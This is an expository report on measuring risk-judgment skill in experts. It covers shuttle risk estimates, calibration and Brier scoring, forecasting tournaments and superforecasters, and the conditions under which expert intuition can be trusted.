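# Risk judgment as a skill, and how to test it in experts

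## What risk judgment means and how it is scored

Risk judgment means estimating, from incomplete evidence, how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers do it when they certify a rocket, and governments do it when they assess how dangerous a new technology might become. People who need such an estimate usually ask an expert in the subject, assuming that whoever knows most about a system can best judge how likely it is to fail. Psychologists and statisticians have been testing that assumption for more than half a century, with mixed results. Their work has also raised the question of whether judging risk is a separate skill that could be measured in experts before anyone relies on their estimates. This question matters now for artificial intelligence, because specialists give very different probabilities of catastrophe and there is no earlier catastrophe to check them against.

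The space shuttle is a well-documented case in which knowledge of a system did not ensure a sound estimate of its risk. The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

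Engineers' estimates for the main engines differed too widely to support the conclusion that the engineers knew the risk and the managers didn't. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, put the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers knew their own engine, yet their estimate was at least a hundred times lower than the consultant's.

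Even 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle was probably too low. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce a retrospective NASA calculation that puts the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12. They estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis of the risks understood at the time would have found. These figures also come from models, and analysts calculated them after learning how two shuttles had been lost. Experts can also overestimate risk. According to one estimate from the Apollo years, 30 astronauts would die before three came home safely, but the program lost nobody in space. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA's official policy came to favor "engineering judgment" over "probability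 numbers", and that the agency therefore failed to collect test and flight statistics that could have corrected experts' estimates.

The shuttle story involves several skills that should be distinguished. Knowing the subject includes knowing how the rubber seals in the booster joints behave when hot gas reaches them. Estimating a probability means turning that knowledge into a number for the next flight. NASA officials went wrong at this step. They had correctly measured the erosion at a third of the depth that would cause failure, but they then announced a "safety factor of three", although the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Judging severity means saying how bad the failure would be. That was easy for the shuttle, because everyone understood that a burst joint could kill the crew, but elsewhere it is a large part of the difficulty. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland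 security official, told a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that success in a disaster can mean 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000.

The remaining step is choosing what to do, which depends on values as well as estimates. A launch director might accept a 1 in 100 risk because the mission is worth it, or refuse a much smaller one. Kayyem wanted to rely on prediction "up to the point of decision" and on human responsibility after that. Someone can estimate a risk very well and still make a bad decision, so estimating and deciding need separate tests.

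The ability in the middle of this list, covering probability and severity, has no agreed name or definition. In *Risk Intelligence*, Evans (2012) uses the title phrase for the ability to estimate probabilities accurately, which leaves out severity. *Numeracy and risk literacy* uses "risk literacy" for a practical ability to evaluate and understand risk in order to make skilled decisions, which ties the term to decision-making. In workplace and regulatory writing, "risk competence" often means being able to manage risk in one's job, and the term can apply to organizations as well as people. This report uses "risk judgment competence" as a working label for making accurate and consistent risk judgments and knowing how uncertain they are. It covers how likely and how severe an outcome is, but not what to do about it.

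### Agreement with the facts and agreement with the rules

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls two long-standing tests, correspondence and coherence, the gold standards of good judgment. Correspondence tests whether judgments are accurate, meaning that they agree with the facts, so most of the things a judge called likely should have happened. Coherence tests whether judgments are consistent with the rules of logic and probability, which one can check without waiting for the outcome.

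Two of those rules matter most. The first is that when exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to one. The second is that the probability of two things both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, illustrate the second rule with the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, which is 4/52 times 3/51, or about 0.0045. Few people can guess the product, though most can work out each step. In a risk assessment, an analyst who gave a chemical leak a 3% chance and a fatal chemical leak a 5% chance would be breaking the second rule, and a reader could see the error without inspecting the plant.

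Wright and colleagues compare coherence and accuracy to the reliability and validity of a measuring instrument. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long is wrong in the same way every time, whereas an elastic one can't be trusted for any measurement. By this reasoning, judges must be coherent to be systematically right, but coherence doesn't guarantee that they are. The evidence linking coherence to accuracy in individuals is weaker than the logic suggests. A 1994 study by Wright and other colleagues found no relationship between how incoherent people were and how badly their probabilities matched outcomes. In an earlier experiment, they had people estimate the probabilities of a complex event's simple components, then combined the estimates using the rules of probability. The combined probabilities were necessarily coherent, but they matched outcomes no better than the same people's direct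 guesses.

Mellers and colleagues also report that most studies find only weak connections between coherence and forecasting accuracy. But they describe several teams that gave people coherence problems, weighted each person's forecasts by their score, and got group forecasts more than 30% more accurate than an unweighted average. Perhaps a connection too weak to show which of two people is the better forecaster can still improve the combined forecast of a large group.

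The nuclear industry provides an example of coherence without correspondence, where a calculation can combine its probabilities correctly and still miss the accident that happens. The Reactor Safety Study, the first modern analysis of its kind, combined the chances of many component failures to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. Three events are few, and the study concerned only American reactors, so the fourfold gap is uncertain. Their account of the causes is stronger evidence. They attribute Three Mile Island to inadequate control-room instruments and Chernobyl to operator errors of a type that analyses at the time did not model.

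When the facts never become known, a more limited check is whether a judge gives the same answer to the same case twice. A doctor who puts the same patient's risk at 30% one time and 55% another must be wrong at least once. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 62% of the repeats, the two answers were within 10 percentage points of each other. In 13%, they differed by more than 20 points.

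### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Scoring judgments for correspondence with what happens requires numbers, because a vague phrase can fit either outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He said high-status forecasters have little incentive to be more precise, because at best they tie with everyone else and at worst they lose standing.

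Once a judge does give numbers, two properties matter. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how far the judge's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score combines both. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all the forecasts:

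$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero means certainty that was right every time, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two forecasters predict the same ten events, three of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 30% chance. The squared error is 0.49 for each of the three events that happen and 0.09 for each of the seven that do not. These add up to 2.10, so A's Brier score, the average over the ten events, is 0.21. Forecaster B gives a 60% chance to five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the rest. B's squared error is 0.16 for each of the three that happen, 0.36 for each of the other two given 60%, and zero for the remaining five, so B's Brier score is 0.12.

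Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A gave each of the ten events a 30% chance, and three happened. B gave five of them a 60% chance, and three of those happened; B gave the other five a 0% chance, and none happened. A's forecasts are useless for deciding which of the ten events to prepare for, while B's rule out half of them. A third forecaster, C, picks out the same five events as B but gives them a 90% chance and the others 10%. C separates the cases as well as B does but overstates how sure one can be about the first five, since only three of them happened.

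| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% for five, 0% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| C | 90% for the same five, 10% for five | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The columns fit together by a formula. Glenn Brier published the score in 1950, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts, a split that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes as standard:

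$$BS = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, here 30%. Uncertainty depends only on the events. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the score of someone who knows only the base rate (how often events of this kind happen).

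C has a better Brier score than A despite being worse calibrated, so a good Brier score does not prove good calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists inferring good calibration from a good score as a common mistake, along with comparing scores across different sets of events. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. If only one event in ten happens, a judge who gives every event a 10% chance scores 0.09, which looks better than B's 0.12 even though the judge has not distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

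Calibration can also improve in practice without a detectable improvement in resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. One group practiced with an image classifier that displayed cautious probabilities. When tested afterwards without the classifier, the group made less confident judgments, and its calibration error had fallen from about 0.063 to 0.041. The experiment found no evidence that the group had become better than the others at distinguishing the two types of cell.

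### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A judge who knows the scoring rule might try to game it, for instance by moving every probability closer to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if stating any others gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, as a few lines of algebra show.

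Suppose someone believes that an event has probability $q$ and says $p$. By that person's own lights, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty for misstating a belief. It equals the square of the difference between the probability the person believes and the probability they state, so it is zero only when the two are equal. Someone who believes 30% and says 10% adds 0.04 to the expected score.

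Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Even a proper rule removes the reward for dishonesty only if the forecaster cares about the score. Tetlock's high-status experts, with reputations at stake, may well care more about something else.

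Squaring the error also makes the Brier score poor at detecting misjudged risks of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100. An engineer who states it exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 per flight, and a manager who says 1 in 100,000 has one of about 0.0100. The manager's estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but the expected score is only about 0.0001 worse. A strictly proper rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability would penalize the manager heavily if a shuttle were lost, but it too would show little difference between the two forecasts until then.

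### The interval test

Many risk judgments concern a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, such as how many people a flood would displace or how many hours a pump will run before it fails. Severity is usually a quantity. To test calibration on quantities, the tester usually asks the judge for a low and a high figure that the judge is 90% sure the truth lies between. The tester repeats this over a set of calibration questions, whose answers the tester knows or will soon know, and counts how many answers fall inside the intervals. If the judge is well calibrated, about nine in ten will.

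In this test, an overconfident judge gives intervals that are too narrow, so the true answers often fall outside them, even when the judge knows a good deal and the midpoints are close to the truth. If only five or six answers in ten fall inside, the judge's "90% sure" means little more than an even chance of being right. An underconfident judge gives intervals so wide that they contain nearly every answer but are not very informative. A judge can also cheat by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one, which produces exactly the nine out of ten expected. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method for testing experts therefore gives credit for narrow intervals as well as for hits.

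Another version of the test gives people plain statements and asks how sure they are that each one is true. Evans gave more than 6,000 people an online test of 50 statements, half of them true and half false (such as "Africa is the largest continent"), and concluded that high risk intelligence is rare. In this format, overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. The novices in the blood-cell experiment were clearly overconfident at the start, when they classified roughly 70% of the cells correctly, yet almost half their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The curve that the researchers fitted to the answers implies that a stated 90% corresponded to a real chance of about two in three.

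### Why one outcome says little

Even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, three in ten of them will not happen. Each of those forecasts scores 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and newspapers may say the forecaster was wrong.

A good outcome is also weak evidence that a risk judgment was right. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and officials had taken the earlier successes as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%; if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The record was therefore likely under either estimate. Even if the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance was about one in eight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the source of the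 retrospective figures, found no appreciable improvement in safety over the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet addressed the main sources of risk.

The accident itself was more informative. It was strong evidence against 1 in 100,000, since at that rate the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. It barely helps to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 12, because a first loss on exactly the 25th flight is about equally likely under either. So one outcome can be strong evidence against an extreme estimate, but it can't show which of two moderate estimates is more accurate, and most experts who disagree about a risk give moderate estimates.

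Ten interval questions are too few to tell whether a judge is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten 90% intervals, there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the true value. A judge whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials.

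Brier scores may not distinguish a perfect forecaster from a flawed one even after hundreds of events. Hoessly simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and another whose probabilities had random errors of up to 20 percentage points. Over 300 events, the perfect forecaster typically scored between 0.144 and 0.190, and the flawed one between 0.156 and 0.203. These ranges mostly overlap, and they still overlap at 1,000 events. Much of the noise cancels if both people answer the same questions, which is the main reason to run tournaments rather than compare career records. But an expert on rare catastrophes may not see even one relevant outcome in a lifetime.

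Because outcomes are so scarce, people who accept all these measures still disagree about where to find competence in judging risk. Some look to generalists, especially the "superforecasters" identified by their accuracy in tournaments, and take their track records as proof of a skill that transfers between subjects. Others trust domain experts, but only in fields like weather forecasting, where quick, clear feedback has taught people how reliable their probabilities are. Cooke and those who follow him would not accept any expert on reputation and would first test each one on questions from the relevant field. Others think the choice of person matters less than how one asks the questions, lets the experts confer and combines their answers. Some also hold that nobody has shown competence in judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, such as the kind people fear from AI, because no forecast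 of such an event has ever been checked against an outcome.

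## The view that risk judgment is a general skill shown by a track record

The case for trusting generalists comes mainly from Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania. They hold that some people are better than others at estimating the probability of events across a wide range of subjects. Researchers can identify these people by scoring many forecasters on the same questions. A résumé shows what someone knows, but they think only scored forecasts show how well that person turns knowledge into probabilities.

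Tetlock came to this position by testing experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his 2005 study, *Expert Political Judgment*, in which 284 specialists made about 29,000 predictions on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes the results more harshly, saying that many of the experts did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple algorithms, such as extending the recent trend.

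People often cite the study as proof that experts cannot forecast. Tetlock and his co-authors object that he did not design it to bring out anyone's best performance. He had promised anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so nobody's reputation was at stake.

The experts also differed from one another, and some of these differences carried over between subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report that in the 2005 study, experts' calibration inside their specialty had a correlation of 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For resolution, the correlation was 0.31. Calibration was almost unrelated to how relevant experts thought their expertise was to a question (0.09). These results support a general skill, but only a partial one, since a correlation of 0.39 means that calibration inside a specialty accounts for about 15% of the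 variation in calibration outside it.

### The intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. The intelligence community chose the questions, about 500 over four years. A typical question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012 (quoted in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Each question had a fixed list of answers and a date by which the correct answer would be known. Half the questions stayed open for less than three months. According to Kokotajlo, the organizers picked questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

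Forecasters could change their probabilities on any day, and the organizers scored each day's standing forecast. They used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the simpler formula, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60%. The 40% and 60% margins seem to be reductions in Brier score.

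At the end of each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next year. If luck had put them at the top, they should have fallen back toward the average on new questions. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that the elite teams did not fall back in either of two consecutive years. Individuals were less stable than the teams. Kokotajlo estimates that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which is still far above the 2% expected from luck alone.

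In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Tetlock (2015) also describes differences in skill among ordinary participants as surprisingly consistent over time. The 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years.

The superforecasters' later success doesn't cleanly measure their individual skill, because they had also gained able teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues say they still wanted to find out how well these people would have done without the title. There is some evidence that superforecasters could distinguish between close probabilities. When the project's researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10 points, so that 58% and 62% both became 60%, accuracy fell significantly.

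The tournaments also tested only part of risk judgment. Their questions covered politics and economics, mostly less than a year ahead, and excluded very unlikely events. Forecasters did not have to estimate how severe a harm would be. The results therefore do not show how well superforecasters forecast AI, or any catastrophe decades away.

### What the winners did, and how much it helped

The project credited its success to several practices, but the researchers tested only some of them by randomly assigning people to use the practice or not. For the rest, they only observed that accurate forecasters tended to use them. In the table below, the percentages come from Tetlock and colleagues and the correlations from Atanasov and Himmelstein.

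| Practice | Measured effect or association | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | About 10% better | Comparison with other research programs |
| Probability training | About 10% better | Random assignment |
| Working in teams or prediction markets | About 10% better | Random assignment |
| Combining forecasts by a tuned formula | A further 35% over a plain average | Different formulas applied to forecasts |
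| Mentioning comparable past cases | Correlation with accuracy of 0.18 and 0.32 in two studies | Correlation only |
| Updating often | Correlation with accuracy of 0.32 to 0.49 | Correlation only |
| Updating in small steps | Correlation with accuracy of 0.45 to 0.49 | Correlation only |

Starting from the base rate means finding it before looking at what is special about the case. One tournament question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. A forecaster using this method would first find out how often rulers facing comparable revolts had fallen within a few months, and then adjust that figure for the state of the Syrian army or the opposition. The project asked trained forecasters to label their written explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that using comparison cases was the only principle significantly associated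 with success.

Mellers and colleagues reported in a 2019 chapter that frequent updating was the strongest single behavioral predictor of accuracy. A forecaster who put the chance of Assad's fall at 15% might raise it to 18% after a defection and lower it to 14% after two quiet weeks. It's less clear that small updates cause accuracy. Someone whose first forecast was badly wrong has to make a large correction later, so large updates may just be a sign of early mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters both overreacted and underreacted to news, and that underreaction was the bigger problem.

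The training took an hour or less and taught people to look for several sets of comparable cases, average the estimates they found, imagine different futures, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Its benefit lasted through all four years. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, is the best-known paper on the project's experiments. It supports training, teaming and "tracking", the project's word for grouping the best forecasters together. Teams beat people working alone in each of the four years, despite the risk that teammates would copy each other's errors. Team members shared information, answered each other's questions and encouraged the less involved.

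Aggregation, or combining many forecasts into one, gave the largest gain. The project's formula averaged the forecasts in the form of odds and then pushed the result away from 50%:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{a/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is each person's probability, $P$ is the combined one, and $a$ is a number estimated from earlier questions. If three people all say 70% and $a$ is 1.5, the combined forecast is about 78%. It goes beyond 70% because each person has seen only some of the evidence and so stays cautious, while the group as a whole has seen more. The formula also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a record of accuracy or effort.

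The largest gain came from a formula, which is a difficulty for the view that competence lies in the person. A defender of the general-skill view can reply that the formula's weights depended on track records. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite newer work suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than the method used to question them or combine their answers.

### Past accuracy against psychological tests

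A track record takes months to build, so a psychological test that could identify good forecasters on the first day would be useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein draw on their 2021 study with David Budescu, which used a later IARPA program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In 2018, 326 volunteers chose which of 188 geopolitical questions to forecast. In 2019, 547 paid online workers did the same with 398 questions. Everyone first took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

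Accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated with accuracy on the second half at 0.36 among the volunteers and 0.54 among the paid workers. Scores on individual tests correlated less strongly with accuracy. The correlations were about 0.15 in the first year and 0.3 in the second for number series and statistical puzzles, and about 0.1 for political knowledge. All the tests together, along with age, gender and education, accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first year and 11% in the second.

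Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. With 80 questions resolved in the first year, a model using both performance and tests accounted for 57% of the differences in later accuracy. The model measured past performance with a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. With a plain average of past scores instead, it accounted for 34%.

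Past performance also included how active people had been. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts made predicted later performance better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved. Early on, a track record may therefore mainly identify people who put in effort. Tests still help when no record exists, and researchers have since built short tests of forecasting skill for such cases.

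### Why a track record needs about 100 questions

Atanasov and Himmelstein advise well-resourced organizers to start with thousands of forecasters, ask them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. They offer 100 questions as good practice without deriving the number, but a simple calculation shows why roughly that many is reasonable.

Suppose the true chance of every event is 50%. Forecaster D says 50% each time and always scores 0.25 on the simpler version of the Brier score. Forecaster E is always off by 20 points, saying either 30% or 70%. E scores 0.09 when the event goes the way E leaned and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.29. D is the better forecaster by 0.04 per question, but on any single question the difference is either 0.16 in E's favor or 0.24 in D's. E still has the better average about 15% of the time after 24 questions and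 about 2% of the time after 100.

More generally, suppose one forecaster always states the true probability $q$ and another is always off by $d$. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the average) when the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

With $q$ at 50% and $d$ at 20 points, $n$ is 100. If the weaker forecaster is off by only 10 points, $n$ is 400. The calculation also assumes that the two people answer the same questions and that the outcomes are independent. Ten questions about one war may be only as informative as two or three independent questions.

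Twenty questions can be enough to improve on a psychological test across hundreds of people, but they are far too few to certify one expert. When winners are chosen from thousands of entrants, some will have done well by luck, even over 100 questions. The superforecasters' results in later seasons are therefore much stronger evidence of skill than the scores that first earned them the title.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

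Kokotajlo quotes a statement that the Good Judgment Project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by "25 or 30 percent", and that professional analysts with classified information traded in that market. This is narrower than the claim enthusiasts often make, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by about 30% even though the analysts could read classified information.

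A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The comparison therefore set the project against a price that a group of analysts produced by trading. It did not compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, or with analysts' usual written assessments. The project's aggregation formula alone improved on plain averaging by 35%, so a margin of 25 or 30% could have come partly or even mainly from how each side combined its members' opinions.

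The quoted statement omits how many questions the comparison covered and how actively the analysts traded. According to the statement, superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market, whose traders had no classified information, by about the same margin. The similar margins are equally consistent with classified information adding little to the market's accuracy on these questions and with elite teams beating markets regardless of who trades in them. The result is impressive for a project that relied on volunteers using public sources, but it doesn't show that a generalist's judgment is 30% better than a specialist's.

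### A score that counts timing

A second objection concerns the scoring. The usual tournament score starts on the day a person first answers a question, so someone can improve it by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, reanalyzed the project's public data with scores that remove this advantage. The data contained 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. They define foresight as the ability to predict accurately, with accuracy becoming more important as time passes and the question gets easier. Their preferred score is

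$$TWBS = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,B_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}$$

where $T$ is the number of days the question was open and $B_t$ is the Brier score for day $t$. On a yes-or-no question, any day without a forecast counts as 0.5, the score for knowing nothing.

On a ten-day question, one person might assign the right answer a probability of 80% from the first day, while another waits until the ninth day and then assigns it 90%. The late forecaster does better on the usual score, with 0.02 against 0.08 (lower is better). The time-weighted score is still 0.08 for the early forecaster but 0.33 for the late one.

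Schuler and colleagues found small benefits from training and teams with the usual score, but none with the scores that account for timing. They suggest that training sessions and team meetings may have taken up people's time and delayed their forecasts. Another of their scores fills blank days with 0.5 but weights all days equally, and it agreed almost perfectly with the time-weighted one. So the penalty for blank days probably matters more here than the extra weight on later days. If so, training may still help people give better probabilities once they answer, without making them answer sooner. The usual score seems more relevant for an expert whom a government consults once about a risk, while timing matters more for someone whose job is to watch a threat and give warning.

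The extra weight on later days is debatable. Under this score, someone who is wrong early and right late beats someone who does the reverse. Schuler and colleagues argue that an early success followed by a late error was probably luck. People who have to prepare for a disaster might still prefer the forecaster who was right early.

The reanalysis weakens the case for the recommended practices more than the case for lasting individual skill. Membership in a superforecaster team had by far the strongest link with good scores, and the link was stronger on the time-weighted score (a coefficient of −0.85) than on the usual one (about −0.56). Personality and thinking style explained very little, and Schuler and colleagues conclude that a person's past foresight is the best guide to their future foresight. However, they prefer the time-weighted score partly because it gives superforecasters better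 marks, so those marks aren't independent proof that superforecasters have more foresight.

### Grading a public record afterwards

Most experts never enter a tournament, so anyone who wants their track record has to build it from their public statements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, did this in 2026 when it graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress it had published the year before.

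Grading a scenario is harder than scoring a tournament because a scenario describes one course of events, often without the probabilities that a Brier score needs. The grader can still mark each claim whose date has passed as true or false. For quantities, the grader can compare the predicted change with the actual one. If a scenario had a test score rising from 40% to 80% in a year and it reached 65%, the actual rise was 25 points, or five-eighths of the predicted 40. This comparison shows whether events moved faster or slower than predicted, but without a probability for each claim, the grader can't tell whether the forecaster was calibrated.

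Forecasters who grade themselves also decide the close calls. Tetlock and colleagues write that forecasters whose predictions fail tend to defend them by saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Forecasters who grade themselves can use either defense to count a miss as a partial success. Vague claims make this easier because they can fit either outcome.

Selective recall can make guesswork look like skill. Someone who makes twenty even-odds guesses will get about ten right, and can later list only those. A track record avoids this problem if it includes every prediction made before a certain date, in its original wording, and someone other than the forecaster judges the outcomes. Even a complete and fairly graded record may contain less evidence than its length suggests. Thirty claims from one AI scenario may all depend on a single assumption about how fast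 AI progresses, in which case they test the forecaster's judgment only slightly better than one claim would.

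## The view that experts judge well only where feedback has taught them

Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than they predict hail. Auditors can be expert at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. If they are right, one has to ask which task someone is doing and whether their work could have taught them to do it. It makes little sense to ask whether they judge risk well in general, or even whether they are an expert in their field. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) likewise argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks of their field, because no set of general traits distinguishes good experts in every field.

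### Shanteau's theory of expert competence

Shanteau (1992, *Competence in experts*) tried to explain why decision researchers had found experts' judgments biased and flawed, when cognitive scientists had found that experts think better than novices in nearly every respect. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had studied people who work on stable material, such as physicists. Both groups could therefore be right about the experts they had studied.

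His theory makes competence depend on five components:

1. knowing enough about the subject
2. having the psychological makeup typical of experts
3. having the thinking skills that hard decisions require
4. being able to use good strategies for reaching a decision
5. working on a task that suits expert judgment

Four of the five describe the person, so the theory doesn't locate competence entirely in the task. But an expert who has the first four can still fail if the task is unsuitable. The paper contrasts the features of tasks that experts tend to do well with those of tasks they tend to do badly:

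| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The things they judge stay the same | The things they judge keep changing |
| They judge objects | They judge behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
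| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly.

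The lists can't show which features matter most, because the features tend to occur together. A grain inspector, for example, judges a stable object repeatedly and has objective tests available. Comparisons within one profession are better evidence, since the same auditor, with the same training, does well on one task and badly on another.

### A regular environment and a chance to learn it

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would turn out, and made good decisions that way. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He remained confident even after results from the training school showed that his assessments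 were almost worthless.

They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. A burning house probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many burning houses. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Questioning the nurses about particular cases revealed warning signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice but lacks reliable signs to learn, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen.

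An environment can be regular and still uncertain. In bridge, one pair of players contracts to win a certain number of tricks, and everyone knows within minutes whether they have succeeded. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. This is one of the clearest cases of good calibration within a domain, and it fits the two conditions well, since a serious player sees the results of thousands of similar deals.

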